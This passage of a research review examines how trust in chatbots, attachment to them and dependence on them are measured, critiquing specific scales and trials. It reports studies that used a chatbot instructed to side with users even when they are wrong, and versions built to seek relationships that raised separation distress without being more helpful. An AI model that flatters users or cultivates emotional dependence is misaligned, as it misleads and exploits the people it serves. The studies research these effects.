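Perceived risk was more closely related to competence trust (absolute correlation 0.60) than to affective trust (0.27). Many people apparently feel close to an AI they also consider risky. The loadings matched between China and the United States, but some intercepts did not, so comparing the two countries' averages requires care.

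### Good intentions without a distinction between them

Sun and colleagues ended up with benevolence and integrity in one factor. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether people separate the two. They gave 403 American adults an eleven-item scale, based on Mayer's theory, that covers competence, benevolence and integrity. After allowing for measurement error, the correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966, which means they shared about 93 percent of their variance. The researchers merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

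Judgements of a person's benevolence and honesty should sometimes differ, since a loyal friend may lie to protect someone and a strict official may follow the rules without caring who suffers. Almost no respondents thought a chatbot was kind but unprincipled, or principled but cold, as some would have if they had definite ideas about its motives. Their answers seem to reflect one general impression of whether the chatbot is well-meaning, so researchers have no grounds for reporting that users consider it benevolent as opposed to honest.

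Ratings of the chatbot's benevolence and integrity may have merged partly because participants filled in the scale before they talked to it, after reading one paragraph about a fictitious new model. They had not seen it keep a promise or comfort anyone. No participants rated a human stranger from a similar paragraph, and those ratings might have merged too.

In the same experiment, half the participants read that an American company had developed the model, and half that a Chinese company had. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not change functionality trust. A company's nationality is little evidence of whether its program cares about anyone, but it may well affect what people think the company wants. So someone who agrees that the model "likely cares about our well-being" may be giving an opinion of its makers.

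### Trusting a source and following its advice

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as taking a chatbot's advice or handing it a task. A user who thinks a chatbot often makes things up, and so has little trust in it, may still rely on it for a soup recipe because a bad soup would do little harm. The same user may trust it to translate a contract but never ask it to, because their employer forbids it.

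*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because an expert is harder to approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that people can put high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the experiment, 123 students answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They learned the correct answer after each discussion. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four discussions. The fifth was about a question the student had felt unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with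 the student.

| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | Students who adopted its fifth answer | Rating for reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

Trust and reliance fell together across the groups, so the trust rating was informative about behaviour. But 61 percent reliance is high for an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. The researchers estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their own answers.

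The rating asked how likely students would be to follow the advice in a real situation, where mistakes have consequences, whereas a wrong answer in the experiment had none. Students may also have accepted an argument on its merits without trusting its source. A further experiment supports this. When the adviser had a good record and students received feedback, a conversation persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A" only 25 percent. On the final question in that experiment, which students had answered correctly and with great confidence, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 21 percent after a conversation. People seem to act on their distrust when they have knowledge of their own to rely on.

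They also need to find out that the advice was wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48 percent and the always-right one 38 percent, but the difference was not significant.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried to lower trust in a chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they are wrong reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. The banner did not reliably reduce participants' belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

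The researchers conclude that warnings change perception without reducing influence. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it sounds, because the effects on trust were very small. Participants' belief that they were right fell by an estimated 0.08, but the uncertainty ranges from a drop of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03, so the drop could be as large as the one in moral trust. Similarly, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust, but both groups moved about equally far toward the chatbot's side of a debate.

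### Cognitive trust on the four tests

Measures of cognitive trust do well on the first test, because a chatbot can literally be reliable or incompetent. People in the robot study rarely declined to answer these items.

Shang and colleagues have the most useful data for the second test. They had 151 people read short descriptions of human and AI helpers, such as a study tutor or a medical diagnostician, and rate them on pairs of opposite words such as "incompetent" and "competent". The ratings formed a cognitive and an affective factor, and the same two factors appeared in the ratings of AI helpers alone. However, "honest" and "fair" fell under the cognitive factor, and the two factors correlated at 0.78, so they are not sharply separate.

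Even if a scale has similar factors for human and AI helpers, its scores may not be comparable, and Shang and colleagues did not test whether loadings and intercepts matched. Behaviour offers some evidence on this third test. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared language-model advisers with human ones, without telling participants which they had. Participants rated the language model as more reliable and adopted its answers more often (83 percent of the time, against 65 percent). A more generous rating standard for machines could explain the higher ratings, but would not by itself explain the difference in behaviour. The comparison is less clear, though, because 53 percent of participants with a human adviser believed it was an AI.

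The fourth test is whether cognitive trust closely follows competence, and it does. The chatbot that gave absurd answers scored 2.00 out of 7 for trust, while the accurate one scored 4.57. Kadambi and colleagues found that raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to medium increased trust by almost two points out of 7, while raising its warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by about half a point.

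### Affective trust on the four tests

Affective trust items about the user's own security, such as feeling safe when confiding in a chatbot, make sense whatever the chatbot is. Items about the chatbot's care or sincerity make sense only if it has motives, and they resemble the items that people declined to answer about robots.

The items do form a factor of their own, but its content has narrowed. Shang and colleagues had to drop "benevolent", "sincere" and "well-intentioned", the words most directly about intentions, because none of them belonged clearly to one factor. The remaining words include "empathetic", "caring" and "patient", which can all describe a manner of replying. A swindler can also be patient and attentive, and a victim who trusts him is mistaken about what he wants.

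Affective trust added to people's general trust in the helpers, but much less than cognitive trust did. In a later experiment with 168 people, a warmer manner raised general trust mainly when the chatbot seemed incompetent. Kadambi and colleagues found that instructing a chatbot to show more affective empathy had no effect on trust. Between people, affective trust tends to survive occasional errors. This is worth checking with chatbots, since a user who feels cared for might forgive a wrong answer about a medicine, but none of these studies examined users' trust after a chatbot made a mistake.

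The third test has the least evidence. As with the friendship items, some respondents may take "caring" literally and others as a description of tone. After the same conversation, the first group could rate a chatbot 1 and the second 6, though both groups would probably give a kind financial adviser similar ratings.

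## Attachment and emotional dependence

Attachment is a bond to a particular other, so someone attached to a chatbot may not want to switch to a more accurate one, whereas someone who only trusts it will usually switch without regret. Researchers have borrowed or written several questionnaires to measure such bonds, but many of these measure something close to attachment instead, such as a general way of relating to people, a craving, or a habit that is hard to break.

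### Four signs of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. An infant cannot survive alone, so it tends to stay near someone stronger and wiser, especially when frightened. Researchers later extended the theory to adult couples, and then to people's relationships with pets, groups and God.

An attached person shows four signs. They seek closeness to their attachment figure, turn to that figure for comfort when distressed (a "safe haven"), and suffer when the two are apart. They also use the figure as a "secure base", meaning that confidence in the figure's support leaves them freer to try new things, as when a toddler wanders across a playground and now and then looks back at a parent.

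A user attached to a chatbot might open it with nothing to ask, write to it after a quarrel, find the courage to apply for a job because it will be there that evening whatever happens, and feel miserable during an outage. Each of these alone has other explanations, since people also write in a diary after a quarrel and an outage upsets anyone with a deadline. It is much harder to explain all four without a bond when they involve the same chatbot.

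### Liking, trust and habit without attachment

A person can like a chatbot, trust it or feel empathy for it without being attached to it. A commuter may enjoy joking with a companion chatbot every morning, but read the news when the app is down and not think about it again. An accountant may trust an assistant to check formulas, but switch as soon as another one makes fewer mistakes. A user may feel sad when a companion describes its lonely evening, then close the app and forget about it.

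People can also be attached to a chatbot they hardly trust. Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion chatbot every night since her divorce. She knows it invents facts, and she would never follow its advice on medicine or money. But she writes to it whenever she is anxious, and she cannot sleep when it is offline for an evening. Adults can be attached in the same way to a parent whose judgement they stopped trusting years ago.

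Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, describe a milder real case. They interviewed seven undergraduates, all regular ChatGPT users with a romantic partner. One student who tended to avoid closeness generally did not go to their partner when their emotions were strongest, but felt able to go to the AI at any time. The student was using ChatGPT as a safe haven, at least in part. All seven were aware of its limits, and one called it "still just a machine". None described themselves as anxiously attached, so the interviews leave out the people who, according to the theory, would cling most.

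*Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) distinguishes attachment to AI, which is an emotional bond, from technological dependence, which is reliance that may come from habit or inertia. Someone who opens the same assistant every morning out of habit would adjust to another within a week. Manoli and colleagues cite research on Replika users for whom the relationship kept its emotional value even when they talked to the chatbot less. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of attachment.

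| Concept | Example | Would an equally good replacement do? |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment style | Worrying that anyone close will leave | The question does not arise, because the tendency shows in many relationships |
| Attachment to this chatbot | Turning to this companion when upset and missing it when away | No |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling unable to cope without the chatbot | Perhaps, if the need is for any company |
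| Habitual use | Opening the chatbot without thinking | Yes, after a short adjustment |

### Attachment style

Attachment style is a person's usual way of being close to others. Researchers mostly describe it with two dimensions, attachment anxiety (worry about rejection and abandonment) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). People low on both count as securely attached.

Fang and colleagues measured attachment style with the Adult Attachment Scale, which Collins and Read published in 1990 in a paper on dating couples. It has three parts: comfort with closeness, confidence that others will be available, and worry about being abandoned or unloved. Fang and colleagues cut it from 18 items to 9, dropping items with low factor loadings and keeping the parts equally long. They treat the combined score as a measure of a person's general tendency to become attached to others.

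If the combined score simply adds the three parts, very different people can get the same total. A secure person might average 5 out of 5 for comfort, 5 for confidence and 1 for worry. Someone who is unsure about closeness, doubts that others will be there and worries constantly might average 3, 3 and 5. Both total 11. Any link between the total and loneliness could therefore come from worry, comfort or both. None of the items is about a chatbot.

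Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 twelve statements about romantic partners, such as one on needing a lot of reassurance of a partner's love, and a separate set about ChatGPT. Users with more attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, for instance that it was easier to share personal struggles with it than with people. This links how people feel about partners to how they use a chatbot, but it does not show that they are attached to the chatbot, because sharing struggles with it is at most one of the four signs of attachment.

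The only item about dependence in that survey was "I worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks." Answers to it might not reflect how much people rely on ChatGPT, since some people worry easily and others may rely on it completely without ever thinking about it.

### A scale for relationships with AI

Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, tried to measure attachment toward AI itself. They first checked whether AI serves as an attachment figure. In April 2024 they recruited 56 AI users, with an average age of 24, through a Chinese social networking app, and adapted a questionnaire about whom people turn to. The questionnaire covers three of the four signs of attachment and includes distress at separation only as part of seeking closeness.

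| Sign | AI is among those the participant... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | most likes to spend time with | 23% |
| Seeking closeness | doesn't like to be away from | 45% |
| Safe haven | wants to be with when upset | 20% |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice | 75% |
| Secure base | would first tell about an achievement | 16% |
| Secure base | can always count on | 39% |

Yang and Oshio counted AI as serving an attachment function if a participant said yes to either of the two questions about it, and they report that 77 percent used AI as a safe haven. Nearly all of that comes from the question on advice. People also take advice from sources they aren't attached to, such as encyclopaedias, and only a fifth of participants wanted to be with AI when upset, which is what a safe haven is for. Yang and Oshio also report that 75 percent used AI as a secure base, but the figure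 can be at most 55 percent, because only 9 people said yes to one question and 22 to the other.

The new wording also made it easier to say yes. The original questions ask which person someone most likes to spend time with, so a respondent has to put one person above everyone else. The adapted questions ask only whether AI is "included among those", so a user can say yes without ranking ChatGPT anywhere near a partner or a mother.

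Yang and Oshio then built the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. They gave 63 people 20 statements, ten on anxiety and ten on avoidance. Some came from scales about partners and pets, and others were based on users' own descriptions of AI. After factor analysis, they kept seven statements. Four are about anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", and three are about avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI." They dropped every statement based on users' own descriptions, including one about fear of becoming dependent on AI.

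The same two factors fitted the answers in a later study with 242 valid participants, and scores a month apart correlated at 0.69. The fit is decent evidence that the items form two groups. But the researchers wrote the items as two groups, and so few items remained that it would have been surprising if some had fitted better with the other group.

The items also cover less than the factor names suggest. Yang and Oshio describe anxiety toward AI as a need for reassurance and a fear of inadequate responses, but all four anxiety items are about wanting affection or commitment, and none mentions fear. One is about wishing that the AI's feelings were as strong as the user's. A user who is sure that the AI has no feelings might wish for them even more, or might find the wish absurd and disagree.

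Low scores are even harder to interpret. In research on couples, a person with little anxiety and little avoidance is considered secure. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to repair spreadsheets doesn't want its affection, and may not object to opening up to it because the occasion has never arisen. This person would look securely attached without having any bond with the program. The scale describes how people experience a bond with AI, so researchers need separate evidence that the bond exists.

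People's attachment scores toward AI were only weakly related to their scores toward other people, with correlations of 0.17 for anxiety and 0.00 for avoidance. Researchers therefore cannot use a general attachment scale to infer how someone feels about a chatbot. Anxiety was also nearly uncorrelated with how often people used AI (−0.03), although Yang and Oshio had expected anxious users to turn to it more often.

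### Dependence and problematic use

Emotional dependence differs from attachment because a secure bond can leave a person less needy. For example, a toddler who trusts a parent to be there plays further away. Research on couples also separates the two, and *The Impact of Insecure Attachment on Emotional Dependence on a Partner* treats insecure attachment as something that can lead to dependence. Its dependence questionnaire has 23 items, including one on dropping one's plans whenever the partner shows up. That item doesn't carry over to chatbots, because they don't show up unannounced.

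Fang and colleagues took their dependence items from a shorter questionnaire by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), which divides dependence on a partner into submission and craving. Submission means adapting to the partner and giving way, while craving is an urgent need for the partner, together with disturbed states of mind. Fang and colleagues used only the five craving items and replaced the partner with the chatbot. Leaving out submission is reasonable because a chatbot makes few demands and does most of the adapting itself, but it also removes from the measure much of what makes dependence on a person harmful.

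Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adapted the craving items more carefully. They reworded those that still sounded romantic, had five experts judge them, and tested them on adolescents before giving them to pupils at six Chinese schools. In the main sample of 1,589 pupils, whose average age was 14.6, the five items formed one factor with an alpha of 0.946. The items were clearly distinct from a scale of addiction to short videos, with a correlation of only 0.22. The researchers note that they did not test whether the items differ from general frequency of AI use or from problematic use, which are the things most likely to be confused with dependence.

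Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that causes harm, such as lost sleep or neglected work. The eleven-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale was designed to measure use of a technology rather than a relationship. Most of its items, including those on failed attempts to cut down and on opening the chatbot without meaning to, would apply equally well to a video game.

Two items on the problematic use scale describe signs of attachment. "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" is close to a definition of a safe haven, and "I experience anxiety or irritability when unable to access the chatbot" describes distress at separation. An attached user who spends only fifteen minutes an evening with a companion chatbot would agree with both and so score higher for problematic use, even if nothing in their life has suffered. Part of any correlation between attachment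 and problematic use may therefore come from this shared content.

### A partner that can withdraw

The adapted dependence scale includes the item "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." The item presupposes a partner that can decide to withdraw, as a person does when they stop calling. A user whose chatbot answers at any hour has never experienced this, and may disagree with the item for that reason or because they would not mind. Other users may take "distances itself" to mean a refusal to discuss some topic, a colder tone after an update, or a conversation that the chatbot has forgotten.

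Another item, "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available", has the opposite weakness, since a programmer with a deadline could fully agree with it. Suppose the programmer gives it a 5, gives a 3 to the item on being unable to bear losing access, and gives a 1 to the other three, for an average of 2.2. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 after the first week, so someone with no emotional tie to the chatbot would look more emotionally dependent than most of them.

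Few people can make the comparison needed to answer the item "I sincerely believe that I need the chatbot more than others need theirs." Most people have seen how their friends behave in love, but hardly anyone has watched their friends use a chatbot.

Yang and Oshio left abandonment out of their scale because they think AI, which is programmed to be always available, cannot withdraw of its own accord. This is true of the program, but the company that runs it can raise the price, change the chatbot's personality or shut it down. A user who agrees with an item on fear of abandonment may therefore have a realistic worry about the company's finances, whereas the same answer about a person usually reflects a fear of not being lovable enough. An item that named the event, such as "I worry that the company will close this chatbot", would at least show which fear the user has.

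### Companionship without separation

Banks avoided borrowed items, but the resulting scale measures machine companionship, not attachment. It is based on a definition of companionship as a coordinated connection that develops over time and that the user values for its own sake and experiences as positive. Of the 12 items kept from a pool of 54, seven form a factor about a rewarding exchange, for example that the connection "is inspiring" or "makes me better", and five form a factor about being together, for example that it "is a strong bond". When Banks gave the 12 items to another 249 people, one measure of fit was good and another fell short of ideal, and the two factors correlated at 0.77.

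No item asks about missing the companion or suffering without it. The definition requires the connection to be positive, so a user who feels miserable whenever the app is closed cannot report this. People who scored high on rewarding exchange also tended to have strong practical reasons for using the chatbot, which suggests that a chatbot that is a good language tutor could score well. The items on being together are closer to attachment, but the one on "mutual care" also depends on whether the user thinks a chatbot can care.

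Banks also found no link between scores and how long ago the user had created the companion, although a bond that needs time to grow should be stronger after two years than after two months. Companionship with a chatbot may form quickly and then level off, or people whose interest faded may have left before the survey. A one-time survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

### When a chatbot changes or disappears

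Real separation or loss is a better test of attachment than a questionnaire about an imagined one, and companies have occasionally provided such tests. In February 2023 the company behind Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Users complained on forums that their companions had turned cold or were no longer the same, and the company later restored the feature for existing customers. According to Manoli and colleagues, after complaints about its withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI restored the model for a time and worked to make its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier".

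These events are useful evidence because the companies imposed the changes on everybody, so users' distress cannot be the result of their own decision to leave. The Replika update also shows that a chatbot can, in effect, distance itself. A user who had disagreed with the item about distancing a month earlier, because the situation had never come up, could agree with it after the update and mean it literally. The user's score would then rise without any increase in attachment.

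But the complaints show much less than a measurement would, because they come from people who chose to post and leave out users who were not bothered. Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, so even 100,000 unhappy users would be one in 7,000. A tiny share of users can easily be enough to make a company reverse a decision. The Replika complaints come from people who chose a companion app, a group in which strong bonds are more likely, so they cannot show how common attachment is among people who use general assistants.

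Users also complained for different reasons. Some Replika users had lost a feature they were paying for. Some GPT-4o users may have liked its prose style or built their working routines around it. Others may have felt that they had lost someone. Making GPT-5 warmer would satisfy people who missed the way GPT-4o talked, but it would do little for anyone attached to GPT-4o itself.

A researcher could separate these groups by measuring attachment before a chatbot's planned withdrawal and following the same people afterwards. Those with high scores should be more distressed than equally heavy users with low scores, and less willing to accept an equally capable successor. This would directly test whether scores relate to other things as they should, the fourth test of transfer. Weekly ratings of separation distress can show whether such feelings grow, but ratings made while the chatbot is still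 available are forecasts, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

Ordinary outages would provide a gentler test. Fang and colleagues used an automatic message classifier with a category for distress when the chatbot is unavailable, so a researcher could look for such messages once a service returns. The same search among people who use the chatbot only for work would show how much of the distress is just annoyance.

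### Whether attachment is the right word

There is a good case for using the word "attachment" for what some users feel toward chatbots. Attachment, like liking, is the user's own state, and researchers already apply attachment theory to people's relationships with pets and with God. A chatbot replies at once, remembers at least some of what it has heard, and never loses patience, which are qualities people look for in someone to turn to. Some users do turn to a chatbot when they are upset. When a company changes it, some of them ask for the old version back even though a newer one is available, as the theory would predict if they were attached to that particular version.

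Researchers have mostly found the signs of attachment one at a time, in different people and with weak items. Asking a chatbot for advice doesn't show that someone seeks comfort from it, and using it often doesn't show that they seek closeness. In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) found that people felt more connected to Replika the longer and more intensely they used it. But they had asked their 58 participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for two weeks, and emailed them a daily reminder. People who open an app because a researcher asked them to are not seeking it out, and feeling connected after two weeks is very different from feeling distress at losing someone.

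The secure base has the least support of the four signs. Someone who says they "can always count on" a chatbot may mean only that it seldom breaks down, and none of these studies tested whether having one makes people bolder elsewhere in their lives. Yang and Oshio also note that a chatbot cannot touch anyone. Touch matters for how bonds form in childhood and adulthood, so they think attachment to AI may be weaker or may depend more on the AI's words.

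The objections to calling users attached are strongest for ordinary users. In Yang and Oshio's later study, the average for anxiety toward AI was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most people disagreed with the statements about wanting its affection. In the Elon University poll of people who use AI socially, more expected not to miss it at all than to miss it a lot. For a minority who seek out one companion, rely on it for comfort and grieve when it changes, "attachment" is probably the right word, and "habit" would be too weak. For everyone else, a high score on one of these scales is better described in the items' own terms, as wanting reassurance, needing access or enjoying the company.

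## Whether the scores predict dependence and well-being

A scale with awkward wording can still be useful if people who score high on it become dependent on a chatbot, or lonelier, more often than people who score low. Testing this requires following the same people over time, which five teams did for between three weeks and a year. Four of them also assigned people to different chatbots or different amounts of use, so the differences in outcome could not all come from the kind of person who chooses a chatbot.

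### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues ran a trial at MIT and OpenAI that 2,539 people began and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text only, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine conditions with about 109 finishers each. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

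Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so if people in all nine conditions became a little less lonely, the cause could have been the chatbot, a change of season or the experience of taking part in a study. Six in ten of those who enrolled did not finish. People who found the chatbot dull had good reason to leave, so the 981 who finished may have liked it more than most people would.

At the end of the four weeks, participants rated the chatbot on the adapted scales of attraction, trust and empathy. The researchers estimated how strongly each rating was associated with each outcome. The figures below come from the first version of the paper, dated March 2025. Each β is the difference in the outcome associated with a one-step difference in the rating. The last column covers the abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

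| Rating at the end of the trial | Outcome | β, first version | Link in the revised abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | More emotional dependence | 0.13 | Yes, without a figure |
| Social attraction | More emotional dependence | 0.04 | Yes, without a figure |
| Social attraction | Less socialising with people | −0.04 | Not mentioned |
| Perceived emotional contagion (the chatbot seems to catch the user's emotions) | More emotional dependence | 0.04 | Not mentioned |
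| Affective state empathy | Less loneliness | −0.06 | Not mentioned |

All five coefficients are small. If β is measured in questionnaire points, a participant who trusted the chatbot two points more than another would end about a quarter of a point higher on the dependence scale, which runs from 1 to 5. If β is in standard deviations, trust accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in dependence. The other four coefficients are at most half as large as the one for trust and dependence.

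Most participants were hardly dependent. The average dependence score was 1.45 at the first measurement, where 1 is the lowest possible score. That average could arise if 70% of people gave the lowest answer to every item and the other 30% averaged 2.5. A single coefficient would then describe neither group well, since trust might be strongly related to dependence in the smaller group and unrelated to it in the larger one. The researchers took this first measurement after a week of chatting, so anyone who became dependent within days would already have had a raised score.

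### Why the links are hard to interpret

Participants rated trust, attraction and empathy only once, at the end of the trial. Some may have come to depend on the chatbot because they trusted it, while others may have become dependent first and then judged it trustworthy, since few people like to think they need something unreliable. Random assignment does not show which came first, because the trial randomized the chatbot's voice and the topic, and trust cannot be randomly assigned.

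Answers to two questionnaires about the same chatbot will also correlate for reasons unrelated to either construct. Suppose a general tendency to give high ratings correlates at 0.4 with both the trust score and the dependence score, and nothing else connects the two scores. They will then correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is more than the largest coefficient in the table if those coefficients are standardised. Controlling for each person's starting dependence removes part of this effect, because someone who gives generous ratings in week four probably did so in week one. It does not remove the effect of enthusiasm that grew during the trial.

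The scales also overlap in content. Affective trust includes feeling secure when confiding in the chatbot, social attraction includes thinking of it as a possible friend, and one dependence item is about unbearable emptiness when the chatbot "distances itself". Someone who regards the chatbot as software will reject all three, while someone who regards it as a companion may accept them. Part of the link between trust and dependence may therefore arise because the two scales measure the same attitude with weaker and stronger wording.

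The researchers ran many such tests and call them exploratory. With four outcomes and, say, ten ratings, there are forty pairs, and on average two would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. One regression table in the first version also lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the observations. Counting each person five times would explain the figure (981 × 5 = 4,905, less nine estimated quantities). That would treat repeated answers from one person as independent evidence and could make the margins of error too narrow by a factor of up to 2.2. If the researchers handled the ratings in the same way, some of the weaker links may not be statistically significant.

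The abstract of the first version emphasized differences between voice and text, although one analysis in that version, a model of repeated answers, found no effect of the assigned conditions. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions on any of the four outcomes. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and that trust and social attraction were linked with dependence and problematic use. It is mildly reassuring that these two links remained after the revision, but both versions use data from the same 981 people, so the second does not replicate the first.

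### Changing the chatbot

Ideally, a study of whether feelings toward a chatbot cause harm would assign people to have those feelings. Kirk and colleagues came as close as seems possible by assigning people to chatbots more or less likely to produce them. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,820 reached the last session, a far lower dropout rate than in the ChatGPT trial.

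Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional matters and half debated British policy, and about half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a further questionnaire about a month later.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Every Friday they rated signs of attachment, including separation distress (sadness that the conversations were "finished this week"), reliance on the chatbot, and perceived understanding, which combined feeling connected with feeling understood. The table compares the average ratings for the two relationship-seeking versions with those for the two distant ones.

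| Rating, from 0 to 100 | When | Relationship-seeking minus distant |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Reliance | Weekly | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |

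The versions caused these differences, because participants were assigned to them at random. The differences also show that a company can raise attachment scores without making its chatbot more helpful.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between liking something and wanting more of it from addiction research. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still crave a game they no longer enjoy. In the chatbot trial, liking and wanting diverged. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Separation distress, or sadness at no longer talking to the chatbot, rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by an average of 1.7 points a week.

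The drift was small, however. Participants' ratings of how engaging they found the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, perhaps because of the item's wording. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a pause until Monday, but in the fourth it meant the end of the conversations. The same score in weeks two and four may therefore reflect different levels of attachment. This is again a problem of measurement invariance, here across time rather than between people and chatbots. The bond may have formed early but not shown in the ratings until participants were about to lose the chatbot. The final rating is still the most useful of the four, because it concerned a separation that was really about to happen.

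Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2 percent and fell for 18.1 percent, while 13.8 percent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The other 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one additional person in this last group for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. But they sorted people only by the direction of change, so the group would include a participant whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by two, as well as someone who had become strongly dependent.

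To check the ratings against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44 percent did it. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye. This is good evidence that the item measures something that affects behaviour.

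Some of those goodbyes were surely only politeness. People who had a single conversation also said goodbye, though at about half the odds, which implies a rate of roughly 28 percent. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. Goodbyes were also no more common overall with the relationship-seeking versions than with the distant ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8 percent felt worse about it afterwards.

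### When attachment rises and well-being stays the same

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Compared with the distant versions, the relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (margin about ±0.05) and social health by 0.04 (margin −0.02 to 0.10). So four weeks with a chatbot that raised separation distress by 6 points had little or no effect on people's emotional or social health.

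The same result bears on the ChatGPT trial, where people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised slightly less. In the other trial, the relationship-seeking versions moved participants 14.5 points out of 100 from seeing their chatbot as a tool toward seeing it as a friend, one of its largest effects. Participants' social health did not suffer, as it should have if seeing a chatbot as a friend quickly drew people away from others. The two trials asked about friendship and measured social life differently, but their participants chatted a similar amount. The link in the ChatGPT trial therefore looks more like a difference between people than an effect of seeing the chatbot as a friend.

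The evidence on dependence points the other way. The versions that made the chatbot more of a friend also increased reliance, separation distress and the intention to seek AI companionship in future. The sense of friendship may not have caused the distress, since the chatbot's warm manner could have produced both directly. The trial also does not show whether the most attached users were those who saw a mind in the chatbot, because the weak correlation for perceived consciousness (about 0.3) was not with attachment.

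Conversation topic had a small effect on emotional health. People who talked about their emotions for a month ended 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The researchers think the emotional conversations didn't harm people but meant they missed a chance to improve, because those participants ended about where the single-conversation group did, while the policy group ended slightly higher.

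### Comparing chatbot users with other people

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the comparison that the ChatGPT trial lacked. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants answered a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health, which covers things like belonging in one's community. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. With roughly ninety people in each group, a simple comparison would usually detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but would often miss a much smaller one.

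The researchers did find that Replika users who ascribed more human qualities to the chatbot reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. In the published version, Guingrich and Graziano report that people with a stronger wish for company ascribed more human qualities to the chatbot, but loneliness was not linked to this. They conclude that a desire for connection leads people to humanise the chatbot, which in turn makes it affect their relationships.

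Their measure of impact does not distinguish harm from benefit. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been on a seven-point scale, and the researchers took the distance from the neutral answer, 4, so a user who answered 1 and a user who answered 7 both get an impact of 3. The ratings also reflect users' own beliefs about what the chatbot did. Someone who thinks of Replika as a person will naturally assume that talking to it affects how they talk to others, as they would with a new friend, whether or not anything has changed.

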